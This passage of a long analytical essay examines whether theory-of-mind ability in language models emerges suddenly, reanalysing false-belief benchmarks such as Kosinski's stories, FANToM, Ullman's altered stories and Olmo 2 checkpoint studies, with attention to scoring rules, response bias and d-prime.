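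So the longer list of prompts is enough to explain the fall from 60% to 20%, but systematic errors are still possible. If some stories were confusing throughout, the model's errors would cluster in a few tasks and it would solve more of the others, which would raise its score. A particular weakness on the controls would lower it. These two effects could roughly cancel out, and only separate scores for each type of story would distinguish them.

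The fall from 90% to 60% needs a different explanation, because the scoring rule hadn't become stricter. Kosinski's first preprint required six correct answers per task, while the revised stories required only four. If we take these numbers at face value, accuracy per prompt fell from about 98% to about 88%, so the stories themselves must have become harder.

The original story about the cat in the basket ends by saying that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". The final version drops this sentence, and John comes home and wants to play with the cat. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) warns that sentences like the one removed are a strong clue, because they tell the model what it is supposed to work out. We can't tell how much of the fall came from removing this kind of help, but p depends on how the story is written as well as on the model.

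When the ability seemed to emerge depended on both the stories and the scoring. In a March 2023 revision, Kosinski reported that davinci-001 solved about 40% of the tasks, similar to children aged three and a half. The three davinci models therefore scored about 40%, 70% and 90% on the original stories, which looks like steady progress from 2020 to 2022. On the final test, they scored 0%, 5% and 20%, and the steep rise came with ChatGPT-4 in 2023.

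### Conversations in which someone leaves the room

FANToM, a second theory-of-mind test with all-or-nothing scoring, allows a better check on the independence assumption because Kim and colleagues also published the scores for its parts. It has 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. The model has to choose what Kailey would think the breed is, either "golden retriever" or an answer saying she doesn't know. It also has to list everyone who can answer a question about the breed, list everyone who knows that the dog is a golden retriever, and say yes or no for each person separately.

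All of these questions depend on who was there when Linda spoke. The all-questions score therefore gives credit only if a model gets every one of them right. (A stricter version adds a question that the model answers in its own words.)

GPT-4, in the version that Kim and colleagues tested in June 2023, chose the right belief 73.3% of the time. It got the full group of questions about who could answer right 28.6% of the time, and the full group about who knew the fact 29.0% of the time. If errors on these three parts were independent, the all-questions score would be

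0.733 × 0.286 × 0.290 ≈ 6%.

The actual score on FANToM was 12.3%, twice what multiplying the scores on the parts would predict. So the errors were correlated, as one would expect if a model that keeps track of who was in the room tends to get everything right, and one that loses track fails several questions at once. For FANToM at least, multiplying the parts makes the scoring look harsher than it is.

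Kim and colleagues also tested graduate students in computer science, who scored 87.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the students didn't have to answer the yes-or-no questions. But most of the gap would remain without those questions, because GPT-4 correctly listed everyone who knew the fact only 36.4% of the time and couldn't have scored above that.

The all-questions score exaggerates changes in both directions. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4 again in October, its score on the belief choice fell from 73.3% to 68.4%, while its all-questions score fell by two thirds, to 4.1%. None of the other models they tested without extra training or step-by-step reasoning had an all-questions score above 0.6%, so someone who looked only at this score would see almost nothing until GPT-4.

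On the belief choice, ChatGPT-3.5-turbo scored 53.5%, about what guessing would give, but davinci-003 scored 17.7%. Random errors can't explain a score so far below 50%. Kim and colleagues had deliberately made the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones, and davinci-003 probably chose them because of that overlap. Its score here is much better evidence of a systematic error than its falling score on Kosinski's tasks.

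Kim and colleagues had a good reason for the strict scoring, however. They wanted to catch what they call illusory theory of mind, where a model answers one question correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. After extra training on FANToM conversations, one model, Flan-T5-XL, chose the right belief 93.4% of the time, almost exactly the human rate, but its all-questions score was 53.7%. Scoring only the belief question would have missed that the model often couldn't say who knew what.

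All-or-nothing scoring is a good test of whether a model follows a conversation reliably, but it can't reliably show when the model started to improve. Kim and colleagues concluded that theory of mind had not yet emerged in these models "in any manner". The low all-questions scores support the weaker conclusion that none of the models was reliable.

### Tasks that need every step

The main reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that their algebra is correct but the jumps still matter. Wei gives one version of this reply when he argues that people often need the exact answer. He also calls partial credit arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, gives 37 and 98 the same credit when the right answer is 38, because each has one wrong digit, even though 37 is much closer. Researchers also tend to work toward whatever their benchmarks reward, which Wei considers a reason to choose metrics that match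 the behavior they want.

In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a language model to an athlete training to jump over a one-meter hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost one. This agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues. But Barak doesn't think every emergent ability is a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a series of steps to all go right. For these tasks, p^L describes the task itself, and it would apply to a person attempting the task too. Often nobody knows the steps in advance, so we can't measure progress on each one. That makes it hard to predict which new tasks a model will be able to solve with ten times the training compute, even if its loss is perfectly predictable.

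The per-prompt estimates for Kosinski's models illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose a task requires 50 correct judgments in a row about what somebody believes. A model that is right 90% of the time would complete the task about once in 200 attempts, while one that is right 98% of the time would complete it in more than a third of attempts. That difference matters to anyone relying on the model or worried about it, and changing the metric doesn't remove it.

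How well this reply defends the jump in a particular study depends on whether the situation being tested requires getting everything right. In FANToM, it does, at least partly. Someone who talks to Kailey after her coffee break has to remember throughout the conversation that she doesn't know about the dog, and a single slip can cause confusion. In Kosinski's study, the model sees each prompt separately, and the eight stories are alternative versions of the same events. Nobody would need a model to handle all eight versions of the story about Sam's bag of popcorn at once. Kosinski combined them to rule out lucky guesses and shortcuts, which is sensible, but it means that much of the sharpness in his results comes from the design of the test.

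## The case that the tests do not measure theory of mind

A rising score is evidence about theory of mind only if a model needs theory of mind to score well, and a third group of researchers doubts that it does. If models pass false-belief tests by a shortcut, the shortcut will seem to arrive suddenly under all-or-nothing scoring and gradually under a continuous metric. Neither curve is then evidence of when a model began to reason about beliefs.

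### Small changes to two stories

In February 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman wrote four altered versions of each of two stories from Kosinski's study. Each version keeps the plot but gives the character a way to know the truth, or at least removes the reason to be fooled. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* reports how davinci-003, the best model in Kosinski's first preprint, completed them. The table lists the probability of "chocolate" in two sentences about Sam and her bag of popcorn.

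| Version of the story | Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate | Sam loves eating chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend told Sam to ignore the label, and Sam believes her friend | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

"Chocolate" is the right answer only in the top row.

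The story about John's cat went no better. The model still expected John to look where he had left the cat when the containers were made of glass and clear plastic, when the cat sat on top of them instead of inside, and when Mark had phoned to say he was moving it. Adding that John looks carefully around the room didn't help. The model even gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thinks it is still in the basket. (That story also says that neither man knows what happened while he was away, which is true but misleading.)

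Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but it probably memorized the easy answers, because a general method for multiplying would also work on larger numbers. The analogy suits an exact procedure, but it's less clear that it suits theory of mind, which people themselves apply unevenly.

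### The same changes across the whole set

Two stories are a small sample. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied the same kinds of alteration across Kosinski's 40 original stories, which gave them 183 test items. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from his owner.)

GPT-4 answered correctly on 97.5% of the unaltered transfer stories and 83.3% of those in which someone told the character about the move. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent and 0% when the objects were on top of the containers, while the much weaker davinci-002 had scored 66.7% and 71.4%. So the newer model was better when the character was mistaken and worse when the character could see the truth. We'd expect this pattern if part of the improvement was a growing tendency to name the place where the object started.

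Shapira and colleagues suggest that such a tendency might come from the training data. People seldom write that someone saw where a thing was and then found it there, so a model trained on their writing learns to predict a surprise. Post-training may add to the problem by teaching models to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that the character can't read.

The zeros call for caution because each rests on only a few stories and answers were scored only as right or wrong. A score of 0% could mean that the glass had no effect on the model's answers or that it almost changed them. Shapira and colleagues also go beyond their evidence when they say that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general, a standard that many adults would fail. Their objection to the word "emerged" is stronger. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether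 GPT-4's training data included false-belief tests, so outsiders can't show that the ability appeared without them.

### Did the models just not understand transparency?

Kosinski replied to Ullman that a few failed tasks don't prove that a model can't solve others, and don't show the ratio of failures to successes. This is a fair reply to eight hand-picked failures, but it doesn't answer Shapira and colleagues, who estimated that ratio for each kind of alteration. Kosinski adds that no study can prove that an ability is absent. This is also true, but it gives no reason to think that the ability is present.

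His better point is that a model can fail these tests because it lacks some other knowledge. Underprivileged children once failed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was. Similarly, davinci-003 may have failed the stories with transparent containers because it didn't understand transparency.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) added one missing inference at a time to 14 stories about a mislabeled transparent container. GPT-4 answered correctly about 20% of the time on the original stories. Changing "transparent" to "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone can see inside. Adding that the character looks at the container after reading the label raised accuracy to about 40%, and adding that she looks and recognizes what is inside raised it to 90%. With a control sentence of the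 same length, in which she recognizes what the label says, accuracy was only 27%, so the extra words alone don't explain the gain.

Kosinski's guess about transparency therefore looks wrong for GPT-4, though he was right that a single missing step could cause the failure. The model didn't infer from "she looks at a clear container" that "she knows what is in it". Keller and Eisenmann count this as a gap in the model's knowledge of the physical world rather than in its ability to represent beliefs. But working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind, and the sentence that fixed the problem nearly gives away the answer. The 90% result shows that GPT-4 could use a character's knowledge once the story had stated it, but the test was meant to measure whether the model could infer that knowledge, which is harder.

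### What a test would have to establish

Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, attribute much of this dispute to the difference between giving the same answers as people and computing those answers the way people do. Studies that report success mostly test the answers, while studies that report failure mostly use altered stories to probe the computation, so both sets of results can be correct.

A model can pass either kind of test without theory of mind. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model can predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. A company can also train a model on the items the model failed, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". They compare this to a program that answers multiplication questions from a table and adds a new entry after every mistake. The program gets more questions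 right without learning to multiply.

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Altered stories are longer and stranger than the originals, and Strachan and colleagues found that people also do worse on them, although models do worse still. A written story also draws attention to details, such as a label, that a child watching puppets could ignore, because readers assume the writer mentioned them for a reason. One altered story from Shapira and colleagues introduces a false label with the words "Yet, confusingly", which strongly hints that somebody will be confused.

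Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the other skills a test demands and control for them, measure human performance instead of assuming it's perfect, and use frozen, preferably open models that nobody can quietly train on the test. They also want tests based on a theory of how people infer mental states, so that a model has to apply the same principle in unfamiliar situations. This is good advice, but researchers don't agree on how people infer mental states, so it isn't settled what computation a model should match.

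### Predicting a move and responding to it

Most of these tests ask a model to predict what a character will think or do. *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability literal theory of mind and contrasts it with functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behavior to the other person. We take for granted that people who have one also have the other.

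Their simplest experiment is a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who plays the same move every time. They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts that move. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward that the model missed by not playing the best response:

regret per round = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r*ₜ is the reward from the best response. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Playing at random earns 0 on average when a perfect player would earn 1, so its regret is 1.

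| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

LLaMA-2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played about as well as random choice would. The newer LLaMA-3 70B still lost 0.24 per round when the prompt gave its partner's actual next move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". The distilled DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason before answering, played very well but predicted badly. Its good play did not extend to partners whose moves depended on its own, against whom its regret in rock-paper-scissors was 0.91.

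The experiment is strong evidence that a prediction score can't substitute for a behavior score. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind, because a partner who always plays rock has no beliefs worth tracking. The learning program in the bottom row does well on both measures even though it mostly just tallies moves and rewards, so a functional test can have shortcuts too.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used more demanding opponents in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a computer-controlled employer tries to anticipate the choice. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5 points per round, far below the human average. When prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing, it earned 27.8, about as much as people did. GPT-5 matched people without that instruction. In a version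 of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and did better than the human players. Sohail and colleagues also fitted models of different reasoning strategies to the sequence of choices, which gives more direct evidence than a score does of the computation that Hu and colleagues care about.

### How models from 2025 do on the old tests

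The unaltered stories are now too easy. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini on Sally-Anne stories, including versions about what one character thinks another believes. Grok-3-mini made one mistake, and the others made none.

They also wrote new stories using seven of Ullman's eight kinds of alteration, because the old ones might have been in the models' training data. Most of the failures from 2023 did not recur. With reasoning on, Claude got full marks on five of the seven kinds of alteration, including all four based on the popcorn story. With reasoning off, it lost credit on several of them. But the models still did badly on the two alterations on which GPT-4 had scored 0%. When the containers in a transfer story were transparent, GPT-5 got half credit and the other models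 got none. When the object was on top of the containers, no model got any credit.

In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It seems to have matched the story to a familiar template. De Haan and colleagues think instead that the alteration is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. A simpler possibility is that the answer isn't clearly wrong, since someone who left a flower on a chest may well turn to the chest first. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has only two questions per alteration and no human comparison.

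De Haan and colleagues also collected results from larger benchmarks, and these contain a clearer warning. On one set of reworded Sally-Anne stories, OpenAI's o3-mini got 62.5% of false-belief questions and 65.5% of true-belief questions right when set to reason briefly. Set to reason at length, it got 99.5% and 28.5%. Its average was 64% both times. Anyone who looked only at the false-belief questions would have seen a model go from mediocre to nearly perfect, when it had mostly become readier to assume that the character was wrong. (Longer reasoning didn't have this effect on o1, another OpenAI model, whose true-belief score rose.)

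The best evidence of real progress comes from a test that is hard to pass by assuming that characters are mistaken. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test by giving the model a list of beliefs to bring about, such as one person wrongly thinking that another is in the lobby. The model does this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. On the tasks that called for false beliefs, it did about as well when acting as when answering questions about a finished story. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on those tasks were about eight times lower when it had to act. However, GPT-5's success varied more than people's when the setting of the same task changed from, say, a hospital to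 a hotel, so it still depended partly on details that shouldn't matter.

These models are all from 2025, and later ones may well pass the remaining stories. But the 2023 versions of the stories have been public for years, so passing them would be weak evidence of theory of mind unless the model also passed new stories.

### A smooth curve can track the wrong thing

Changing the metric wouldn't fix any of these problems. A continuous metric would show smooth improvement for the program with the growing multiplication table, but it would be measuring memorization. If a model became steadily more inclined to name the place where an object started, its log-odds would also rise smoothly on every false-belief story, whether or not it kept track of who saw what.

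A valid test can still fail to give early warning. A large set of altered stories with good controls might measure belief-tracking very well, but under all-or-nothing scoring, scores could stay at zero until a model was already good at tracking beliefs. A test meant to give early warning needs both validity and scores that rise smoothly as the ability improves.

Scoring the altered stories continuously would show how far each alteration moves the answer. Ullman's figures allow a rough version of this. For the sentence about what Sam loves eating, davinci-003's log-odds (base 2) of "chocolate" over "popcorn" were 2.55 in the original story. They fell to −0.69 when the bag was transparent and to 0.85 when Sam had written the label herself, but barely changed when she couldn't read (2.38) or when her friend had warned her (2.64). So the model responded to two of the four alterations, although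 right-or-wrong scoring counts only one of those responses as correct.

These numbers come from a single story, though, and are sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Ullman discovered that an accidental extra space had changed the model's answer about the transparent bag. With the extra space, the log-odds were 0.44 instead of −0.69, which removes about a third of the apparent effect. A warning test of this kind would need many stories, in several wordings and formats, for a trend in its scores to mean much.

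## False-belief performance measured in probabilities

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a test with many more stories, consisting of 192 short passages. Three studies from 2026 used these passages to test open models of many sizes and at many points in training. The three studies are the most direct evidence on whether false-belief performance jumps, although two come from overlapping teams and so aren't fully independent.

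### The shared test

In one scenario, Sean puts his book in a box, and Anna later moves it to a basket. In the false-belief version, Sean has already left for the kitchen when she moves it. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it and then leaves. Each passage stops just before naming the box or the basket. Half of the passages have an explicit ending ("Sean thinks the book is in the") and half an implicit one ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). Trott and colleagues also varied which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last, and they named each place twice in every passage, so a model can't score well by repeating the most recent or most frequent one. These four two-way choices give 16 versions of each of 12 scenarios.

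The score is the log-odds of the starting place over the final place, so a positive number is right for a false-belief passage and a negative one for a true-belief passage. We can split the log-odds into two parts:

false belief: log-odds = b + d/2

true belief: log-odds = b − d/2

Here b is the model's bias toward the starting place, and d is the difference that Sean's knowledge makes. The model gets both versions right only if d/2 is larger than |b|. Suppose d is 2 and b is −1.5. The log-odds are −0.5 and −2.5, so the model answers "basket" both times and fails the false-belief version. If b rises to 0, it passes both. If b rises to 1.5, it answers "box" both times. Someone who tested only false-belief passages would see the model go from failing to passing, although d never changed.

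GPT-3-davinci-002 gave the correct location the higher probability in 74.5% of the passages. The same model solved only 5% of Kosinski's tasks, which implied that it answered between 69% and 83% of single prompts correctly. The smallest GPT-3 models did no better than chance.

The human score used for comparison depends on which participants are counted. Trott and colleagues gave one passage each to 1,156 people online and reported that 82.7% answered correctly. That figure excludes 513 people who failed at least one of two questions about where the object really was. With them included, 73.1% of everyone who named one of the two places were right, slightly below GPT-3. Most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention, so 82.7% is probably closer to what a careful reader would score.

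### Forty-one open models

Trott and colleagues later ran the passages on 41 open-weight models from five families, the largest with about 32 billion parameters. For each model, they tested whether the log-odds depended on what the character had seen (that is, whether d differed from zero), after allowing for the ending and the order of mention. It did for 14 models, always in the right direction. The best models, versions of Olmo 2 13B, reached 74.5% accuracy, the same as GPT-3-davinci-002. Average accuracy across the models was 56.4%.

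The count of 14 depends on a cutoff applied to a continuous measure. A model passes if its effect is statistically significant, and the cutoff rises with the number of models tested, to limit false positives. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, and all seven passed. These passes don't establish that large models have an ability small ones lack, because the larger models faced a lower cutoff. The weakest of the seven had a test statistic only a little above 6, while the lowest passing value among the 41 was 11.9, so some of the larger models might have counted as insensitive in the main group. Trott and colleagues also analyzed all 41 models together and found a clear average effect of what the character had seen.

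Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training data nor instruction tuning made a significant difference once size was in the analysis. The 8-point figure is the slope of a fitted straight line, which is constant whatever the data look like, so it doesn't show that the improvement was gradual. Suppose four models with 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters score 50%, 50%, 50% and 75%. The ability arrives in one step, yet the best-fitting line rises 7.5 points per tenfold increase and the average score is 56%, almost exactly what Trott and colleagues found. Their line explains less than half of the variation between models, even with data and tuning included, so accuracy could still jump within a family of models.

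The larger models don't continue the trend either. They scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, and none beat the best 13-billion-parameter model. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026 and had to complete the sentence without reasoning first, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do. They are more useful for studying how the ability first appears, since many of the models score close to chance.

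### What the verb "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from six families on the same passages. The models ranged from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They also searched the training data of the fully open models for the passages and found no copies. This partly answers Shapira and colleagues' objection about undisclosed training data.

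Larger models did better overall because they improved on the false-belief passages, but they did worse on the true-belief passages. Young children, by contrast, find true beliefs easier. If larger models were simply better at tracking who saw what, they should improve on both kinds of passage, or at least not get worse on either.

The ending of the passage explains much of this. After "Sean thinks the book is in the", models tend to favor the place where the book started, whether or not Sean saw it move. This improves performance on false-belief passages and lowers it on true-belief ones. Implicit endings have the reverse effect. In the notation above, "thinks" raises b.

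The verb "thinks" gives a reader reason to suspect a false belief. If a friend says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store," you suspect that Bo may not have gone, because otherwise your friend could have said "knows". Writers often use "thinks" when somebody is wrong, and a model trained to predict their words can learn this association without working out what the character saw. Trott and colleagues found that the verb pushed human participants toward the starting place about as strongly as it pushed the typical model, with the human effect at the 49th percentile of the models' effects. What the character had seen affected people far more than it affected any of the models.

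Trott and colleagues found that the verb's effect grows with model size, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at all sizes in their sample. Both groups found a large effect, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it even larger in models with extra training for reasoning. Instruction tuning reduced it somewhat.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also directly changed the internal state of the instruction-tuned Olmo 2 7B. They recorded its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on matching explicit and implicit passages, and averaged the differences to get a "think vector". Adding this vector to the activations while the model read other scenarios with implicit endings raised its false-belief accuracy and lowered its true-belief accuracy. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that a signal tied to the verb causes part of the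 model's answers, at least in this model. Because the two scores moved in opposite directions, the vector seems to control bias rather than belief-tracking.

### How much of the rise is response bias

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested four sizes of Olmo 2 at the end of pretraining and published separate scores for each kind of passage. The implicit endings are the better test because they don't contain the word "thinks". On these, false-belief accuracy rises from 4% at 7 billion parameters to 54% at 13 billion and 83% at 32 billion, which would look like a clear case of emergence if those three scores were plotted alone.

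The table adds the true-belief scores for the same endings. Each percentage is based on 48 passages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Parameters | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy | Average | Answers naming the starting place | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 77% | 51% | 24% | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 4% | 100% | 52% | 2% | 0.7 |
| 13 billion | 54% | 90% | 72% | 32% | 1.3 |
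| 32 billion | 83% | 75% | 79% | 54% | 1.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter model named the final place in 94 of 96 passages, so it scored perfectly on true beliefs and near zero on false ones. The 32-billion-parameter model named the starting place about half the time, which is how often the starting place is the correct answer. The larger model therefore had a different default answer and was also better at telling the two kinds of passage apart.

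We can work out how much each change contributed. If half of the passages are of each kind, then

false-belief accuracy = share of answers naming the starting place + (average accuracy − 50%).

At 13 billion parameters, for example, this is 32% + 22% = 54%. Between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, false-belief accuracy rose by 79 points, the share of answers naming the starting place rose by 52, and average accuracy rose by 27. By this count, about two thirds of the apparent jump is a change in response bias. This distortion would appear on any test that scored only false-belief passages, even if the test asked for one-word answers, marked them fairly, and didn't require an exact match or several right answers at once.

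The average still rises by 20 points between 7 and 13 billion parameters, much faster than between 1 and 7 billion. But averaging doesn't fully remove the bias. A model that nearly always gives the same answer will average about 50% even if its probabilities depend on what the character saw, because the bias keeps that answer more probable. When the bias weakens, the average can rise quickly with no change in d.

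Psychologists have a statistic for separating the two, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(F) − Φ⁻¹(T),

where F and T are the shares of false-belief and true-belief passages on which the model names the starting place, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the log-odds vary from passage to passage along a bell curve, d′ is d divided by the spread of that curve, so bias drops out. The 7-billion-parameter model never named the starting place on a true-belief passage, which would make d′ infinite, so the table's values use the usual correction of adding half an answer to each count.

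On this measure, the models' scores rise from 0.1 to 0.7, 1.3 and 1.6, which looks much more gradual. But the value for the 7-billion-parameter model is based on only two answers, and its margin of error runs from about zero to almost 2. The four results fit either a steady rise with the logarithm of model size or a jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models' actual log-odds would distinguish between these more reliably than this reconstruction from right and wrong answers.

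The explicit endings show how much a single word can change the result. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they raise the share of answers naming the starting place from 32% to 88%. With these endings, the model's false-belief accuracy is 94%, higher than the average person's score on the whole test, but its true-belief accuracy is 19%. Across the four model sizes, average accuracy on the explicit endings is 52%, 63%, 56% and 67%, falling at the size where accuracy on the implicit endings rises most. Average accuracy across all four kinds of passage is 52%, 57%, 64% and 73%, with no jump.

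The larger models also had more training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) gives pretraining totals of about 3.9 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, 5 trillion for the 13-billion one and just over 6 trillion for the 32-billion one. The table therefore can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more data.

### Both size and data

Rivière and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model size and amount of training data by testing checkpoints of Olmo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and of Pythia models, an older open family, with 14 million to 12 billion. The Pythia models, trained on only about 0.3 trillion tokens, all stayed around chance, including the one almost as large as Olmo 2 13B. So did the smallest Olmo 2 model, despite its 4 trillion training tokens. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 models improved,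 toward the end of pretraining.

A large model trained on little data fails, and so does a small model trained on a lot of data. Pythia and Olmo 2 also differ in design and in the quality of their training text, so the difference between the families may not be due to data quantity alone. But design and text quality vary much less within Olmo 2, and the models that succeeded there also needed a lot of data first. Whether an ability "emerges" with more parameters can therefore depend on how long the developers trained the models. For example, a plot of the Pythia family would show no emergence at any size.

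Olmo 2 did well on grammar much earlier in training than it beat chance on false beliefs, but the size of the gap is unclear. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared the false-belief passages with BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. They report that Olmo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP after 0.05% of its training tokens and beat chance on false beliefs after 12.5%. They call this about 25 times longer, but those percentages differ by a factor of 250. In their appendix, BLiMP accuracy passes 80% within 25 billion tokens and false-belief accuracy settles above chance after at least 300 billion, a factor of 12 or more.

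Rivière and colleagues also asked Olmo 2 13B where the object was at the beginning and end of the story, and its accuracy on these basic facts generally rose earlier than its accuracy on beliefs. We'd expect this order if the model first builds a picture of the scene and then infers who knows what. However, the picture has odd gaps, since the model could identify the character who moved the object but not the one who first placed it, whose beliefs the test measures.

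### A sudden shift in the log-odds

The strongest evidence for a real jump comes from the same model. Its accuracy had two sudden late changes, a gain on false-belief passages with implicit endings and a drop on true-belief passages with explicit endings. The log-odds plotted by Rivière and colleagues also shifted suddenly, which Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover.

The shift may still be a jump in b, a change in the model's default answer. A jump in d would have pushed the true-belief log-odds toward the final place and improved the true-belief answers. Those answers got worse on the explicit passages, so a rise in b must have outweighed any rise in d.

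A control experiment supports the same conclusion. In another passage, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Rivière and colleagues asked about Marta, who always knows where the wine is. At the end of pretraining, Olmo 2 13B gave "garage" a higher probability than "fridge" after "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Among the other models, only the 14-million-parameter Pythia made this mistake. The verb "thinks" shifted the log-odds by about 3.2 in base 2, a roughly ninefold change in the odds.

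The model was also more likely to predict that Marta would go to the garage when David had missed the move, although what David saw doesn't affect what Marta knows. This effect was about 1.35, or two and a half times the odds. It complicates the finding that 14 of 41 models are sensitive to what a character has seen, because Olmo 2 13B was the best of them. Part of its sensitivity seems to be a general response to stories in which somebody leaves the room, whichever character the question is about. A fairer estimate of d would subtract the effect for Marta from the effect for David.

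Whether or not the shift is mostly bias, it may only look sudden. Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints logarithmically, close together early in training and far apart later, and added the final one. The second half of the 13-billion-parameter model's training covers 2.5 trillion tokens but takes up only 8% of the width of a logarithmic axis that starts at 1 billion tokens, so a change spread over trillions of tokens would look abrupt.

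The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters, could also matter. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. Walsh and colleagues lowered it along a cosine curve. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it was at 55% of its peak halfway through pretraining, 19% after four fifths and 10% at the end. A falling learning rate can raise scores by itself. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion more tokens of the same mix while lowering the rate to zero, its average on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks rose from 69.6 to 74.0.

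But if the learning rate explained the shift, we'd expect another shift in the next stage of training, when the developers lowered the rate to zero. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear difference in the Olmo 2 models' false-belief performance between the start and end of that stage. This makes the learning rate a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out, because the training data changed at the same time.

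Repeated data is a third possible explanation for the shift. *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), an announcement from Ai2, which built the models, gives the size of the pretraining collection as 3.9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model went through the collection once, and the 13-billion-parameter model went through it 1.3 times. The larger model therefore trained on repeated text for roughly the last fifth of its pretraining. Nobody has tested whether this affects false-belief answers. Repetition could explain the shift only if the shift began after the repetition did.

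Kouwenhoven and colleagues used 50 evenly spaced checkpoints per model, or about one every 100 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, which makes their results a useful comparison. They describe true- and false-belief accuracy as diverging during pretraining and don't mention a sudden late step. However, their curves can't rule one out, because a model gets credit only when it answers both the explicit and the implicit version of a passage correctly. This all-or-nothing score can hide or exaggerate a shift in the log-odds.

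False-belief performance also varied considerably from one checkpoint to the next in tests of every available pretraining checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model. If the 13-billion-parameter model fluctuates as much, a few widely spaced checkpoints could show a sudden change by chance.

The missing analysis would plot b and d separately for closely spaced checkpoints from the last 2 trillion tokens. Ai2 has released thousands of checkpoints for the Olmo 2 family, so outside researchers could do this without training a model. If only b jumps, the model changed its default answer. If d also jumps, and the control questions about Marta don't show the same change, sensitivity to what a character knows emerged suddenly in this model, and the choice of metric can't explain it.

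## Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

A sudden rise in d, a model's sensitivity to what a character knows, would be easier to believe if other abilities also jumped under continuous metrics. A few do, but most of these are simple abilities in small models. Whether a curve looks sudden also depends on the variable on its horizontal axis and on whether researchers trained one model of each size or many.

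### A threshold in pretraining loss

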